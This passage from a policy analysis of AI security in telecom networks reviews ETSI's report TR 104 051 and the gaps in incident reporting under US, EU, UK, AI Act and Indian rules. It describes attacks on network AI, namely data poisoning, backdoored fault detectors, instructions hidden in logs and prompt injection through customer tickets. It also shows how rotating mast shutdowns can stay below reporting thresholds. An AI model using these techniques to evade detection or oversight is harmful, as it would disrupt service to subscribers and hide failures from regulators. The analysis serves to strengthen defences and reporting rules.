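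The FCC has since appointed a tenth council, which may pay less attention to AI. According to *Wireless Roundup March 2026* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, the six planned topics include submarine cables, emergency calls and fraud that uses large banks of SIM cards. None explicitly includes AI, though one, on improving network security, is broad enough to cover it.

### Where ETSI's telecom guidance is thin

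ETSI's report on AI in the telecom sector, TR 104 051, is closer to an operator's daily work than any of these documents. It describes how an attacker could exploit each use of AI in a network. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, and it describes most remedies in only a sentence or two. The last column of the table is an assessment based on the experiments and arguments in earlier sections.

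| Use of AI | Attack that ETSI describes | Remedy that ETSI suggests | Weakness of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies | Evasion, poisoning, instructions hidden in logs | None | Operators have to look elsewhere |
| Finding the cause of a fault | Poisoned data or a backdoor leads to a wrong diagnosis | Training on adversarial examples | Mainly a defence against evasion |
| Predicting equipment failures | False warnings, or failures that go unnoticed | More robust training and several models together | Several models can share one false sensor |
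| Repairing faults automatically | A repair that leaves a weakness open, or code with a security flaw | Isolated test environments and detection of malicious prompts | A poisoned model can write flawed code for an innocent prompt |
| Balancing load and handovers | Phones sent to worse cells, or cells overloaded | The same as for predicting failures | The same |
| Sorting tickets | Prompt injection | Cleaning up prompts, and retrieving approved material for answers | No filter recognises every misleading sentence |

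The ETSI report's most serious omission is that it offers no remedy for anomaly detection, because operators rely on these detectors to notice other attacks. The report cites research in which a poisoned detector worked normally except that it consistently ignored one malicious pattern. It does not mention three relevant measures: a trusted reference that the attacker cannot change, limits on each contributor's influence, and removal of outsiders' text from logs, though none of these would be a complete defence.

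ETSI's treatment of tickets is too optimistic. It rates the risk of prompt injection as high for models that read customers' tickets, but expects that cleaning up prompts and retrieving material such as approved answers will "largely mitigate" it. Approved answers can keep a chatbot from inventing a promise to a customer, but they do not prevent a false ticket from misleading the model that decides which team to send. Retrieval also creates a new risk if an attacker can alter the documents. ETSI also suggests feeding solved tickets back to the model, but does not warn at that point that an attacker could poison the model this way.

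The report covers in more depth how to deliver a model to subscribers' phones intact. An operator can send the model over the network's signalling channel, which already protects against alteration and replay, but a large model could crowd out the signals that set up calls and connections. The channel for ordinary data has more room, but if an outside company sends an encrypted model that way, the operator cannot control it. In ETSI's example, subscribers will blame the operator if a model meant to improve handovers works badly, even though another company supplied it. A hybrid method avoids both problems by setting up the cryptographic keys over the signalling channel and sending the model over the data channel.

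### Failures that nobody has to report

Regulators learn about new kinds of attack partly from incident reports. Most reporting duties depend on a visible effect, such as an outage, a break-in or a leak of personal data. A poisoned model may cause none of these, for example if a ticket-sorting model has learned from misleading tickets to send one customer's complaints to the wrong team.

Under US rules, a mobile operator might not have to report an outage that shuts down several masts for hours. Operators must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes (users multiplied by minutes without service). When masts fail, the number of users is the number of masts that are off multiplied by the operator's average number of users per mast. If that average is 1,000 and false readings shut down one mast for six hours, the total is 1,000 × 360 = 360,000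 user-minutes. Shutting down the ring of six masts for two hours would bring the total to 720,000, which is also below the threshold. An attacker who switched off a different mast every night might therefore never trigger a report, although other criteria, such as an effect on emergency call centres, could still require one.

The EU's NIS2 directive defines an incident more widely, as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Operators have to report an incident only if it is significant, meaning it causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A poisoned model that could shut down service in a whole region would probably qualify, but the deadlines start only when the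 operator notices it. It is debatable whether an attacker who only sends extra traffic through a normal subscription has compromised the integrity of any data, since every measurement of that traffic is correct.

UK providers must tell Ofcom about security compromises that significantly affect a network or service. They must also report unauthorised access that enables someone to cause such an effect later. This second duty covers an intruder who has planted a backdoor but not yet used it. It would not cover the subscriber with the extra traffic, who was authorised to use the network.

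The AI Act will add a duty to report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably would not cover an operator's power-saving model. A mast shutdown that ends in the morning is also not an irreversible disruption.

The gap is larger in countries without a general AI law. In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, Agarwal and Nene (2026) examined India, the world's second-largest telecom market. They found that its laws on telecoms, cyber security and personal data focus on attacks and data breaches, and so do not cover failures such as biased decisions or a gradual loss of performance. Agarwal works for India's telecommunications department but writes in a personal capacity.

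One example from the O-RAN Alliance is a model that steers radio beams towards users. Its developers collect training data mostly along a diagonal path through a square area, then test the model on data from the same path. The model passes the test, but people elsewhere in the square get worse service. No existing security rule would require a report, and the operator might not know about the problem.

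Agarwal and Nene propose that operators report high-risk AI failures in a standard format to an existing government body. Their definition covers disrupted, degraded or manipulated services, whether or not anyone attacked the system. That breadth is a sensible starting point because an operator often cannot tell at first whether a wrong decision came from an attack, a fault or drift. Agarwal and Nene acknowledge that operators are reluctant to disclose failures that could harm their business or reputation. Existing public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary contributions and lack the technical detail that telecom engineers need.

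However, limiting the duty to AI would leave another gap. The traffic detector whose baseline an attacker raised by 4% a day was a one-line formula, so its failure would probably not count as an AI incident. A regulator could avoid arguments about what counts as AI by requiring a report whenever corrupted or misleading data causes a harmful network decision above a certain size. The regulator would need to add repeated small failures together when applying that threshold, or an attacker who switches off a different mast every night would still escape notice.
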